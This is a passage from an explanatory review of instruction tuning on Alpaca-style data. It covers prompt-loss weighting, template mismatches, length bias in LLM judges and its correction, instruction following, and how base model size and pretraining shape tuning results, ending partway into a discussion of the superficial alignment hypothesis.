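Whether the training loss includes the prompt seems to matter little on the original Alpaca data. Huerta-Enochian and Ko reran Stanford's experiment on LLaMA-1 7B and Llama 2 7B with ten weights on the prompt loss, from 0 (Stanford's mask) to 1 (no mask). They found no significant relationship between the weight and performance across 13 benchmarks. Their statistical model did not fit these results well, and they ran each setting only once, so they could have missed a small effect.

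They did find a clear effect on data with short answers. They made this data by swapping the instruction and the answer in long-answer records, so that the model had to produce the instruction from the answer. Models trained on these records with a full mask almost always did worst on seven of the benchmarks. Putting some weight on the prompt raised scores by up to 20 percentage points on tests with long answers, and by less than two on the others.

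Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion with Llama-2-7B in *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*. They computed the loss on the instruction as well as the answer, but not on the fixed template text. This helped most when instructions were long and answers short, or when there were few examples. On a dataset of 13,533 examples whose instructions were on average 26 times as long as the answers, the AlpacaEval win rate rose from 4.4% to 9.8%. On 5,305 selected Alpaca records it rose only from 16.3% to 19.5%, and on LIMA, which has long answers, it hardly changed.

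Shi and colleagues think that the extra loss reduces overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples too closely. After training on LIMA, the model trained with the extra loss had a slightly higher loss on the LIMA answers than the standard version (1.45 against 1.37) but a lower loss on answers from a different dataset (1.17 against 1.32). These results fit their explanation. Overfitting is more likely when the training answers are few and short, because they give a model little to learn from and are easy to memorise.

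In a larger study, *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) varied how much the prompt and the answer each counted in the loss, across 525 training runs with five base models and three datasets. For every pairing of model and dataset, some other weighting beat the standard loss, by 6.55% on average. On cleaned Alpaca data, the gain ranged from 0.6% for Llama-3.2-3B to 20% for Mistral-7B.

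The average probably overstates what a user would gain. Chatterjee and colleagues picked the best of many combinations using the same benchmark scores that they then reported, and the best of 35 attempts will usually look better than a single standard run, partly by luck. No combination was best in every pairing, and giving prompt and answer full weight was best in only one of the 15. They also found that training on the prompts alone often improved instruction following over the base model.

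The standard mask is a reasonable choice for Alpaca because its answers are on average more than three times as long as its prompts. Researchers using short-answer data have more reason to try a small weight on the prompt.

### When the template does not match

Training teaches the model to answer when text is arranged in one template, so Stanford wraps each request in the same template when the model is in use. Without the template, an instruction looks more like the web pages and books used in pretraining, and the model may go back to continuing the text instead of answering. The extent of this depends on the model and the request, because some of what the model learned carries over to unfamiliar wording.

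A template from another model can cause a different fault. If the software stops only at that model's end marker, it won't recognise the end token that Alpaca produces after its answer, and the output will run on to the length limit. Small differences, such as an extra space at the end of the prompt, can matter too. Alpaca's answers start immediately after a colon, and many tokenisers treat a space as part of the next word, so the extra space produces a sequence that rarely or never appeared in training.

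Even Stanford's demo didn't fully match the format of the training data. Many training records have a separate input, but the demo put everything the user typed into the instruction field and used the template without an input. When a user pasted in an article and asked for a summary, the request therefore went into a layout that the training data mostly used for shorter, self-contained requests.

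Few studies have measured these faults directly. Chatterjee and colleagues found that models trained with the standard loss were less robust to minor changes in the prompt than models trained with a moderate weight on the answer, but a wrong template is a much larger change. The practical precaution is to test each tuned model in its own template. Wang, Ivison and colleagues did this when they measured toxic output, and they gave base models the same prompts with no template.

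### Why single-turn data do not teach conversation

Each Alpaca record is a single exchange. The template has no place for earlier exchanges, and only padding follows the end token. The model therefore never trains on a follow-up such as "make it shorter", where the right answer depends on what it wrote before.

To train on conversational data, Wang, Ivison and colleagues join each conversation into one sequence, with markers for the user's and the assistant's parts and an end marker after each answer. They mask the user's messages and compute the loss on every assistant answer. The model learns to produce the third answer, for example, from the first three requests and the first two answers. They count an average of 1.0 rounds per record in Alpaca, 1.6 in OpenAssistant and 3.2 in ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that users shared.

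An Alpaca-style model may still handle some multi-turn conversation. A user can paste the earlier exchange into the instruction, and the base model was trained on plenty of dialogue from books and web forums. But the fine-tuning doesn't directly train this ability, which comes from pretraining or from the model happening to generalize beyond the single-turn format.

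## What the tuned model does differently

After instruction tuning, a base model answers a request instead of continuing it, keeps to the task and stops when the answer is complete. Its answers also become similar in length and style to those in the tuning data. These changes are easy to observe, but the quality of the answers and how closely the model follows the wording of an instruction are harder to measure.

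### Answering and stopping

Wang and colleagues raised GPT-3's ROUGE-L score on 119 unseen tasks from 6.8 to 39.9 by training it on Self-Instruct data it had generated itself. Their results suggest that untuned GPT-3's main problem was the form of its output. T5-LM, an untuned model with 11 billion parameters, scored 25.7 on the same tasks, and the much larger GPT-3 is unlikely to be less capable. An early InstructGPT model scored 40.8, close to the tuned GPT-3.

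Most of the 119 tasks come from academic research, so Wang and colleagues also wrote 252 requests like those of ordinary users, on subjects such as email and social media, and graded the answers themselves. Untuned GPT-3 failed at most of these requests. The Self-Instruct version gave acceptable answers only five percentage points less often than InstructGPT. Another version of GPT-3, trained on academic tasks in the same style as the 119, scored 49.5 on the benchmark but did much worse than the Self-Instruct version on the user requests. A tuned model's score therefore depends a lot on how closely the test resembles its training data.

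Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, compared LLaMA-7B with Alpaca-7B, the same model after instruction tuning. Each prompt contained a definition of the task and one worked example. On classification tasks, LLaMA's output exactly matched the correct answer 4.4% of the time and Alpaca's 45.1%. On free-text tasks, ROUGE-L rose from 14.3 to 44.4. Exact matching counts a correct label followed by more text as wrong, so some of the classification gain probably comes from Alpaca stopping after the label.

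*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) describes a base model that often gave the right answer on the BBH reasoning tasks and then carried on with irrelevant text. The paper traces this to pretraining, where end-of-sequence tokens appeared in the input but the model was never trained to predict them. In Alpaca's training, nearly every answer ends with that token as a target.

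### Alpaca against its teacher

Taori and colleagues compared Alpaca with text-davinci-003 on requests from the Self-Instruct user set. The five student authors judged pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote which. They preferred Alpaca 90 times and text-davinci-003 89 times.

This near-tie is weak evidence that the models were equally good. With 179 decisions, the margin of error is about seven points, so the true preference for Alpaca could be anywhere between 43% and 58%. The judges had built Alpaca themselves, and a judge can miss factual errors in a fluent answer. Taori and colleagues acknowledge that the test was limited in scale and diversity. They also noticed that Alpaca seemed to make things up more often than text-davinci-003. For example, it said the capital of Tanzania was Dar es Salaam, but the capital has been Dodoma since 1974.

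Larger tests were less favourable to Alpaca. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers compare models' responses with those of text-davinci-003 on the 805 instructions that AlpacaEval also uses. Alpaca-7B won 40.7% of the time and untuned LLaMA-7B won 6.5%. Wang, Ivison and colleagues tested their own LLaMA-7B tuned on Alpaca data against the same opponent on the same instructions, but with GPT-4 as the judge, and measured a win rate of only 21.4%. They also used a different prompt template, so the change of judge may not explain the whole gap.

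These judgements are noisy. In the AlpacaFarm study, a single crowdworker agreed with the majority of three others only 66% of the time. But the difference between Alpaca and untuned LLaMA is far too large to be due to noise.

### The teacher's length and style

Dubois, Li and colleagues tuned a LLaMA-7B on 10,000 Alpaca records. Its answers were short, like its teacher's, and averaged 278 characters. When they asked it for the five most common causes of stress, it listed work, money, relationships, health and family in one sentence.

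A recent experiment shows more directly that a model picks up its teacher's habits. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), the AllSpark Team tuned copies of one Qwen model on the same questions, with answers and written-out reasoning from three different teachers. The Qwen model was already a chat model, so this was not its first instruction tuning. The table gives the median length of the reasoning, in tokens, on a test about long documents.

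| Teacher | Teacher's reasoning | Student's reasoning after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 2,821 | 2,936 |
| Kimi-K3 | 3,764 | 4,109 |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 7,850 | 7,626 |

Before tuning, the student's reasoning had a median length of 3,026 tokens. The students picked up their teachers' ability less reliably than their reasoning length. Kimi-K3 scored highest of the three teachers on this test, at 27.0%, but its student scored lowest, at 19.7%. In one case the AllSpark Team examined, that student reasoned as briefly as its teacher but overlooked a rule in the instructions.

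### Twelve datasets compared

Wang, Ivison and colleagues compared twelve early instruction datasets by tuning LLaMA models on each, with the same chat format and loss mask throughout. They tested the models on benchmarks for knowledge, reasoning, languages, programming, toxicity and truthfulness, and on AlpacaEval. The table shows how often GPT-4 rated each 13B model's answers above text-davinci-003's.

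| Training data | Source of the answers | Mean answer length in training (tokens) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | Various chat models, in conversations that users shared | 357.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT4-Alpaca | GPT-4 | 161.8 | 63.1% |
| OpenAssistant | People | 212.5 | 58.1% |
| Alpaca | text-davinci-003 | 64.6 | 21.9% |
| Baize | ChatGPT | 52.8 | 21.9% |
| Code-Alpaca | text-davinci-003 | 67.8 | 15.8% |
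| Dolly | People | 91.3 | 13.7% |
| Unnatural Instructions | text-davinci-002 | 23.6 | 8.4% |
| CoT | Academic datasets with written-out reasoning | 53.2 | 6.0% |
| Self-Instruct | GPT-3 | 29.3 | 5.0% |
| SuperNI | Academic datasets | 38.7 | 4.2% |
| Flan V2 | Academic datasets | 31.2 | 3.2% |

Alpaca and GPT4-Alpaca have the same instructions, so the rise in win rate from 21.9% to 63.1% must come from the answers. GPT-4's answers were probably better, but they were also two and a half times as long. The three datasets with the longest answers produced the three highest win rates.

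Wang, Ivison and colleagues also counted the number of different tokens in each 13B model's output. The average count had a correlation of 0.96 with the win rate, so a straight line based on this count alone would account for 92% of the variation in win rates.

A fuller answer uses more different words and may also be more useful, so the correlation doesn't prove that GPT-4 favours length for its own sake. Wang, Ivison and colleagues doubt that token count alone explains its preferences. But their human ratings show that those preferences can be misleading. GPT-4 gave a 7B model trained on a mixture of human and GPT-written data a higher win rate (48.6%) than a 65B model trained only on human-written data (43.4%), while human raters marked more of the 65B model's answers as acceptable.

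Judge preference can also conflict with benchmark scores. The Flan V2 model came last in the table but had the highest MMLU score of the twelve.

### Why judges favour long answers

Longer answers usually contain more information, as *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) notes in a study of models that judge answers about images. A preference for length is therefore often reasonable, but it becomes a bias when the extra words add nothing or the longer answer is wrong. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) describes one test for this bias, which is to pad an answer without adding information and see whether the judge likes it better. Padding may also change the style, so the test may not isolate the effect of length.

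Human judges also tend to prefer longer answers, so replacing the judge model with people doesn't remove the bias. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of answers in several languages, found that both people and judge models slightly favoured longer answers, people a little more so. The crowdworkers in the AlpacaFarm study also preferred them. When Dubois, Li and colleagues trained a model further with reinforcement learning on human preferences, its win rate rose from 44% to 55% and its answers more than doubled in length.

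AlpacaEval's developers at first did not correct for the judge's preference for longer answers, because people showed a similar bias. The public leaderboard then gave model builders a reason to exploit that preference. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed that this was easy. By then, GPT-4 Turbo was both the judge and the reference model. Prompting it to answer in as much detail as possible raised its win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50% to 64.3%, while prompting it to be concise lowered the rate to 22.9%.

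Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if both models' answers had the same length. For each tested model, they fit a formula to the judge's decisions:

P(judge prefers the tested model) = σ(a + b · tanh(d/s) + c · gₓ)

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into a probability. The length difference d is the tested model's answer length minus the reference's, and s is the standard deviation of these differences. The tanh function levels off, so a very large difference counts for little more than a fairly large one. The difficulty of instruction x is gₓ, and a, b and c are the fitted numbers for the tested model. Setting d to zero removes the length term, and averaging the resulting probabilities over the 805 instructions gives the corrected win rate.

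With the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate varied only from 41.9% with the concise prompt to 51.6% with the detailed one. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous models, also rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though a difference of this size could be chance (p = 0.07).

Correcting for answer length raised Alpaca-7B's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 2.6% to 5.9%. It lowered the win rate of Guanaco-13B, a LLaMA model tuned on OpenAssistant conversations, from 3.5% to 3.0%, putting it behind Alpaca. Length may therefore account for some of OpenAssistant's lead in the twelve-dataset comparison. Alpaca's corrected figure is uncertain, because its answers are usually far shorter than GPT-4 Turbo's, which average about 2,000 characters, and the estimate rests on the few pairs of similar length.

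The length correction can also be gamed. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's outputs to a few characters, keeping in full only those that did well and were about as long as the reference. The raw win rate of the altered outputs was 3.7%, but the simple formula counted the losses as an effect of length and raised it to 25.9%. Penalising large values of b reduced this to 12.2%. The published method includes this penalty but does not correct for other biases, such as a preference for lists or for the judge's own writing.

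### Does the model read the instruction?

A model can give a suitable answer without using the whole instruction. For example, if a prompt contains a film review and the words "positive" and "negative", the task is fairly obvious. Kung and Peng tested how much the instruction matters by removing most of it. For classification tasks, they replaced the task definition with a list of the possible labels. For other tasks, they deleted the definition and left the worked example and the input.

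Alpaca's classification score fell only from 45.1% to 41.7%. Its score on free-text tasks fell from 44.4 to 34.8, so the definition did help, but Alpaca kept more than three quarters of its score without it. Kung and Peng trained LLaMA-7B models on the benchmark's own training tasks. These models lost only about three points on either kind of task when both training and testing used the reduced definitions.

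Choosing at random from the permitted labels would score 42.6% on classification, almost as much as Alpaca scored with the full definition. Most of Alpaca's gain over LLaMA's 4.4% could therefore come from producing a valid label. But Alpaca may also have chosen correctly in some cases and been marked wrong for wording the answer differently. When Kung and Peng forced T0, an earlier instruction-tuned model, to pick from the listed labels, its score rose from 34.0% to 51.3%. They don't report an equivalent figure for Alpaca.

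Instructions that contradict the usual task give a clearer test, because a model that only recognises the task will fail to follow them. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, told Qwen3.5 chat models to choose a wrong option, report the opposite sentiment or double the result of a sum. They counted how often each model still gave the ordinary correct answer, using only questions it had answered correctly under normal instructions.

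When told to choose a wrong option on a set of school reading questions, the smallest model, with 0.8 billion parameters, ignored the instruction 95.7% of the time. The rate fell to 80.7% at 4B, 25.1% at 9B and 4.2% at 27B. Larger models also did better on most of the other datasets. One exception was a set of arithmetic problems, where the 27B model failed to double the result 17.7% of the time, compared with 5.2% for the 9B model.

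The wording of the instruction strongly affected how often the mid-sized models followed it. On sentences from financial news, the 9B model's failure rate averaged 57% over three wordings, with a standard deviation of 47 points, so it must have followed at least one wording nearly always and another almost never. These models had much more elaborate training than Alpaca, so an Alpaca-style model of similar size would probably do no better.

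Tuned models can fail to follow even simple format instructions. In *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, Lim and Lim (2025) gave 20 tuned models MMLU questions with the options labelled by numbers, letters or Roman numerals, and told them to reply with the label only. On the same questions and options, average accuracy was 63.1% with numbers, 42.2% with letters and 32.6% with Roman numerals. On a harder version of the test, 99% of replies used a permitted label when the labels were numbers, but only 51% did when they were letters. Many models replied with a number when told to give a letter.

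Lim and Lim conclude that instruction tuning has a fundamental flaw, but their results don't go that far. One 32B Qwen model scored between 78.7% and 79.9% with all three kinds of label, while a 70B Llama model ranged from 8.4% to 80.6%, so the failure is common but not inevitable. They counted only exact matches as correct, so a reply such as "B. Kidney" scored zero even if B was right. They also compressed the models to 4 bits per parameter and tested no proprietary systems.

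Five tuned models were compared with their base versions, with and without worked examples in the prompt, for ten comparisons in all. Tuning raised average accuracy in nine of them but narrowed the gap between label types in only five. The preference for certain labels seems to come at least partly from pretraining, and instruction tuning doesn't reliably remove it.

Tuning can also create habits that later instructions don't override. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) points out that training answers often follow a standard layout with paragraphs or bullet points, and tests whether models can avoid that layout when asked. Newer models still do worse on such requests than on ordinary ones. In the AllSpark Team's tests, Qwen3.8-2.4T scored 95.4 on IFEval, which checks ordinary requirements such as length and keywords, and 84.2 on Inverse IFEval. The much smaller Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 94.2 and 70.8.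 After tuning on GLM-5.2's answers to questions about long documents, the smaller model fell to 88.8 and 61.1, even though its score on the long-document test improved.

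## How the result depends on the base model

The effect of tuning on Alpaca data depends on the base model's size and pretraining. Wei and colleagues found in 2021 that tuning on academic tasks made models of 8 billion parameters and below worse at unseen tasks. The Pythia models allow a cleaner test of size's effect because every size was trained on the same text in the same order.

### Five sizes of Pythia

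Chen, Babkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Oracle Has Spoken*, tuned Pythia models of five sizes, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each of three chat datasets (Dolly, OpenAssistant and ShareGPT), they tuned a separate copy of every model on 10,000 conversations, updating all the parameters. They then compared answers to held-out prompts from before and after tuning. The study didn't use Alpaca, but Dolly, like Alpaca, consists of single exchanges.

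Three automatic judges scored the answers. UniEval, a small model, rates qualities such as coherence from 0 to 1. Themis, a version of Llama 3 8B, gives ratings from 1 to 5. GPT-4 rated four aspects of dialogue from 1 to 10. The table gives GPT-4's average scores for two of these aspects, turn-taking (whether the model replies as a partner in a conversation would) and intent recognition (whether the reply fits what the user wanted).

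| Pythia model | Turn-taking before | Turn-taking after | Intent recognition before | Intent recognition after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 1.02 | 2.29 | 1.00 | 1.65 |
| 410M | 1.24 | 5.08 | 1.09 | 4.45 |
| 1.4B | 1.11 | 6.36 | 1.06 | 6.37 |
| 2.8B | 1.79 | 6.50 | 1.65 | 6.47 |
| 6.9B | 1.82 | 7.25 | 1.75 | 7.56 |

Size made little difference before tuning. The untuned 6.9B model scored far below the tuned 410M model, about a seventeenth its size. When asked for a short essay on Buzz Aldrin's experience on the moon, the untuned 6.9B model produced what looks like an advertisement for an essay-writing service.

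After tuning, model size made a large difference, especially among the smaller models. The 160M model gained 1.3 points in turn-taking, the 410M model 3.8 and the 6.9B model 5.4. The largest model gained the most even though its learning rate was a thirtieth of the smallest model's. Chen, Babkin and colleagues chose the rates that gave the best results on validation data, so the smallest model's small gain probably isn't due to a badly chosen rate.

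On average, the scores hardly changed between the 1.4B and 2.8B models, but turn-taking fell from 6.05 to 5.77 on OpenAssistant and rose from 6.62 to 7.31 on ShareGPT. Differences of a few tenths in the table are therefore weak evidence of a real difference between models.

Two simple measures suggest what the 160M model failed to learn. The first is the share of the answer that repeats words from the prompt in the same order. On Dolly, tuning raised this from 1% to 14%, close to the 15% in the human-written answers. The second is the number of different words divided by the length of the answer, which is low when a model repeats itself. It rose from 0.25 to 0.51 in the 160M model and from 0.27 to 0.76 in the 410M model, compared with 0.82 in the human answers. The 160M model had learned to refer to the question but still repeated itself a lot. Together, the two measures account for 51% of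 the variation in turn-taking scores but only 22% of the variation in intent recognition scores.

GPT-4's four ratings are better read as one measure of general quality than as measures of separate skills. It gave all four in response to a single prompt, and its scores for turn-taking and intent recognition had a correlation of 0.93 across individual answers. Themis's ratings were also highly correlated with one another. The two judges agreed only moderately, with correlations of about 0.65 between GPT-4's turn-taking score and the Themis ratings.

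UniEval showed a smaller improvement from tuning. Its coherence score for the 6.9B model rose from 0.89 to 0.96, though it sometimes gave high scores to plainly incoherent answers.

False answers can also get good conversational scores. When asked whether aliens exist, the tuned 410M model said that there are many species but only one is known to exist, and that the astronomer Edwin Hubble coined the name in 1908. UniEval rated this answer highly for naturalness. The models' average score on a group of standard benchmarks, including MMLU and TruthfulQA, fell slightly after tuning.

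### Similar sizes, different pretraining

The Pythia models share the same pretraining text and vary only in size. To compare models with different pretraining, Wang, Ivison and colleagues tuned four base models of about 7 billion parameters on one mixture of human-written and GPT-written data. One came from OPT, an earlier family of open models from Meta. The win rates are against text-davinci-003, as judged by GPT-4, and the HumanEval scores are based on ten attempts per problem.

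| Base model | Pretraining tokens | Win rate | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 6.7B | 180 billion | 25.9% | 32.6% | 13.5% | 8.9% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 300 billion | 23.5% | 34.8% | 16.0% | 20.9% |
| LLaMA 7B | 1 trillion | 48.6% | 44.8% | 25.0% | 29.1% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 2 trillion | 57.3% | 49.2% | 37.0% | 33.9% |

The same tuning data produced a win rate more than twice as high on LLaMA-2 as on Pythia. Wang, Ivison and colleagues think that the number of pretraining tokens is the likely reason, but that the quality of the text may matter too.

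OPT doesn't quite fit this explanation, since its win rate is slightly higher than Pythia's despite fewer training tokens. With 805 test instructions, a gap of 2.4 points could easily be chance. OPT's token count is also doubtful. Biderman and colleagues write that they chose 300 billion tokens for Pythia to match OPT, so 180 billion may be the size of OPT's dataset, parts of which would have been repeated during training. If the two models had equal amounts of training, we would expect their win rates to be close.

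The models also differ in their training data and architecture. Pythia and OPT were both trained on text from the Pile, whereas about 82% of LLaMA's mixture came from web crawls. Pythia also runs the attention and feed-forward steps of each layer in parallel rather than one after the other. Some earlier researchers had reported that this hurts models below 6 billion parameters, but Biderman and colleagues found that Pythia matched OPT at every size, so this design probably doesn't explain the gap to LLaMA.

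The comparison between LLaMA 7B and LLaMA-2 7B comes closest to isolating the effect of the amount of pretraining text, because the models are the same size and come from the same company. LLaMA-2 was trained on twice as many tokens, and its win rate after tuning was 8.7 points higher, although Meta also changed the data. It also did slightly better than the original LLaMA 13B with the same tuning, which had a win rate of 56.5%. In this comparison, doubling the pretraining text went with about the same gain as doubling the number of parameters.

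Some of the difference between base models appears only after tuning. With worked examples in the prompt, the untuned LLaMA 7B solved 10% of the GSM8K problems and the untuned LLaMA-2 7B solved 12%. After the same tuning, they solved 25% and 37%. A base model's benchmark score is therefore an imperfect predictor of how well it will do as an assistant.

### Size and the choice of data

With the mixture, the win rate of the original LLaMA models rose from 48.6% at 7B to 56.5% at 13B and 62.3% at 30B, then levelled off at 61.8% at 65B. With Alpaca data alone, the win rate was nearly the same at 7B (21.4%) and 13B (21.9%). Replacing the Alpaca answers with GPT-4's raised the 7B model's win rate to 57.3%. On this test, an Alpaca-style model gained far more from better and longer training answers than from a larger base model.

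In another test, the base model clearly affected the results of tuning on Alpaca data. Zhao and colleagues tuned three base models on all 52,000 Alpaca records and tested them on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 scores each answer from 1 to 10. Llama-2-7B scored 3.74, Llama-2-13B scored 5.40, and Mistral-7B scored 5.35, almost the same as the Llama model nearly twice its size.

These results don't necessarily conflict. Models of any size give brief answers after tuning on Alpaca, so AlpacaEval's judge may miss improvements in content that scoring each answer separately would detect. The two studies also used different generations of LLaMA.

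The ranking of datasets can also change with the base model. Llama-2-13B scored higher on MT-Bench when fine-tuned on the full Alpaca set than when fine-tuned on LIMA or the 1,000 Alpaca records that ChatGPT rated highest. Mistral-7B scored lower with the full set than with either of the other two.

### When more pretraining makes tuning harder

More pretraining text doesn't always lead to a better tuned model. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tuned snapshots of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, from different points in its pretraining. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. But after instruction tuning on Anthropic-HH, a dialogue dataset, the 3-trillion-token version did up to 3% worse on AlpacaEval and about 2% worse on standard benchmarks than the 2.3-trillion-token version. The 3-trillion-token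 version was roughly level with one that had half as much pretraining.

Their explanation is that long pretraining makes a model's parameters more sensitive to change. To test this, they pretrained very small models on between 4 billion and 128 billion tokens and added random noise of a fixed strength to the parameters. The longer the pretraining, the more the noise damaged the model's predictions of ordinary text. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate also tended to do more damage after longer pretraining. At first the base model improves faster than its sensitivity grows, so more pretraining text helps, but eventually the damage from tuning outweighs the improvement.

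In the OLMo experiment, snapshots from a single run differ in learning rate as well as in the number of training tokens, so the number of tokens might not have caused the decline. Springer and colleagues avoided this problem with the small models by running a complete learning-rate schedule for each one, and they still found the effect.

This doesn't undermine the comparison of 7B models. The decline in OLMo-1B began at about 2.5 trillion tokens, or roughly 2,500 per parameter, while LLaMA-2 7B was trained on about 300 per parameter. Springer and colleagues found no decline in the 7B OLMo model up to 3 trillion tokens.

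### Pythia tuned on Alpaca

For *Context-level Language Modeling by Learning Predictive Context Embeddings* (2025), Dai, Liu and colleagues tuned the official Pythia models on the Alpaca data with Stanford's settings. On MT-Bench, the 1B model averaged 1.62 and the 1.4B model 1.99. Both did very poorly, since the lowest possible score is 1. Zhao and colleagues measured 3.74 for Llama-2-7B with the same data. Dai and colleagues compared only tuned models, so their scores don't show how much the Alpaca data helped.

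This is compatible with the dialogue study, in which the 1.4B model scored 6.36 for turn-taking after tuning, because a reply can follow the conventions of conversation and still be a poor answer. MT-Bench also includes mathematics, programming and follow-up questions. The training data differed as well, since two of the three chat datasets contain longer answers than Alpaca and some multi-turn conversations.

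Dai and colleagues tested a new model design, ContextLM, which predicts a summary of the next few tokens as well as the next token itself. They pretrained ContextLM models on the same text as Pythia, for the same number of tokens, and tuned both in the same way. The 1.4B version scored 2.37 on MT-Bench, against 1.99 for ordinary Pythia, although the two base models were almost equal on nine standard benchmarks (54.4% and 54.1% on average, without examples in the prompt). Features of pretraining other than the number of tokens therefore affect the result. ContextLM does have two extra layers, though, so the models aren't exactly the same size.

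### Public assistants built on Pythia

Two well-known assistants from 2023 used Pythia as their base. Databricks made Dolly v2 by tuning Pythia on the company's own human-written data, and the OpenAssistant project tuned Pythia-12B on conversations written by its volunteers. Pythia's licence permits commercial use, which LLaMA's did not.

*Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2023) compared these assistants with Alpaca and with Vicuna, a LLaMA model tuned on ShareGPT conversations. One test has 221 items, each with two possible replies, and the model has to pick the more helpful, harmless or honest one. Random guessing would score 50%.

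| Assistant | Base model | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| Dolly v2 | Pythia 6.9B | 52.0% |
| Dolly v2 | Pythia 12B | 56.6% |
| OpenAssistant | Pythia 12B | 57.5% |
| Alpaca | LLaMA 7B | 62.9% |
| Vicuna | LLaMA 7B | 74.7% |

The smaller Dolly did no better than chance. Alpaca scored five or six points higher than both 12B assistants with little more than half their parameters, but the test has so few items that this lead could be luck. On the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, Alpaca scored only 19.5%, below the smaller Dolly's 24.2%. In both tests the models choose between answers instead of writing them, so neither measures how well they respond to a request.

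These scores also can't separate the effect of the base model from that of the tuning data. Dolly's data produce weaker results even on LLaMA 7B, where Wang, Ivison and colleagues measured only about half the win rate they got with Alpaca's data. Alpaca and Vicuna share a base model but are 12 points apart in the table, so the data clearly matter here too.

### How small the base model can be

The minimum scale depends on what the model has to do. A Pythia model needs somewhere between 160 and 410 million parameters to reply in the form of an answer, and it does so much more reliably at 1.4 billion. The 2023 evidence suggests that a model needs about 7 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of pretraining to give answers that a judge often prefers to those of a commercial model from 2022. Pythia 6.9B is large enough by that standard but was pretrained on less than a third as much text.

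The 160M model was probably limited more by its size than by a lack of training text. Like the other Pythia models, it was trained on 300 billion tokens, which is about 1,900 per parameter, compared with only about 150 for LLaMA-7B. The 160M model's ratio is also not far from the point at which OLMo-1B became harder to tune.

Developers have since trained small models on far more text. The company Hugging Face pretrained two of its SmolLM2 models, with 135 and 360 million parameters, on trillions of tokens. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) describes tuning both of these models and three small Pythia models on the same data, with 10,000 examples from each dataset. For the supervised stage it reports perplexity, which is calculated from the average loss per token. The two families divide text into tokens differently, so their perplexities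 are not directly comparable.

Other experiments with small models have similar complications. *Slimming Down LLMs Without Losing Their Minds* (2025) fine-tuned two models of just over a billion parameters on Alpaca data, but used 2,000 records for Llama 3.2 1B and 50,000 for TinyLlama, so any difference between the tuned models could come from the base model or from the amount of tuning. *CLASS-IT* (2025) used very small models trained on roughly as much language as a child encounters. Instruction tuning helped somewhat when the models were then trained further on a specific task, but brought no consistent gain otherwise. The tests covered grammar and facts, not conversation.

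Recent small models can answer ordinary questions but still follow instructions badly, as the 0.8B Qwen3.5 model did when Farajidizaji and Raina told it to choose wrong answers.

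## Why a small dataset is enough

Alpaca's answers contain only a tiny fraction as much text as LLaMA-7B's pretraining data, but training on them was enough to turn the model into an assistant. The usual explanation is that the base model could already produce suitable answers, and fine-tuning only made it do so by default. Researchers have tested this explanation by leaving out more and more of the fine-tuning.

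### LIMA and the superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, gave the explanation its best-known form, the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model acquires its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment (here, any later tuning towards what users want) teaches it which formats to use with users. Zhou and colleagues therefore predicted that if tuning mainly teaches style, a rather small set of examples should be enough.

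To test the prediction, they collected 1,000 examples. They took 400 from Stack Exchange, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from a collection of academic tasks, and wrote the other 200 themselves. The requests varied widely, but the answers all had the style of a helpful assistant. They then tuned the 65B LLaMA-1 model on this set and called the result LIMA.

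On 300 new prompts, crowdworkers rated LIMA's answer as equal to or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time, and text-davinci-003's 65% of the time. They preferred GPT-4's answer the other 57% of the time. They also tended to prefer LIMA's answers to those of a 65B model that Zhou and colleagues had tuned on all 52,000 Alpaca records.

Compared with Alpaca, LIMA cut the number of different examples much more than the amount of training. Its 1,000 answers are about ten times as long as Alpaca's, and the averages in the paper imply a total of about 685,000 answer tokens, a fifth of Alpaca's. Zhou and colleagues also used a version of the model from between the fifth and tenth epochs, whereas Stanford trained its 7B model for three. Counting repeats, LIMA therefore trained on roughly 3.4 to 6.9 million answer tokens, compared with Alpaca's 10 million.

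Two smaller experiments in "LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" support the prediction more directly. In the first, tuning LLaMA-7B on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange answers did not improve the ratings ChatGPT gave its replies. In the second, adding just 30 conversations to LIMA's single-exchange training data raised the share of excellent replies in ten test conversations from 45.2% to 76.1%, and cut failures from 15 in 42 replies to 1 in 46. Thirty examples could hardly teach a model to hold a conversation from scratch, so most of that ability must have come from pretraining.

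An early online comment, *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false*, objected that the evidence was unusually limited, with no benchmark tests. The criticism is fair, because a crowdworker's preference shows that an answer reads well, but the hypothesis is also about capabilities, which LIMA's evaluation hardly tested.

### How many tokens change

If tuning mainly changes style, a base model and its tuned version should agree on most of the words in an answer. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) tested this with Llama-2-7B and its chat version in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. The chat model answered 1,000 requests, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, the researchers gave the base model the request and the answer so far, then checked how highly it ranked the chat model's next token.

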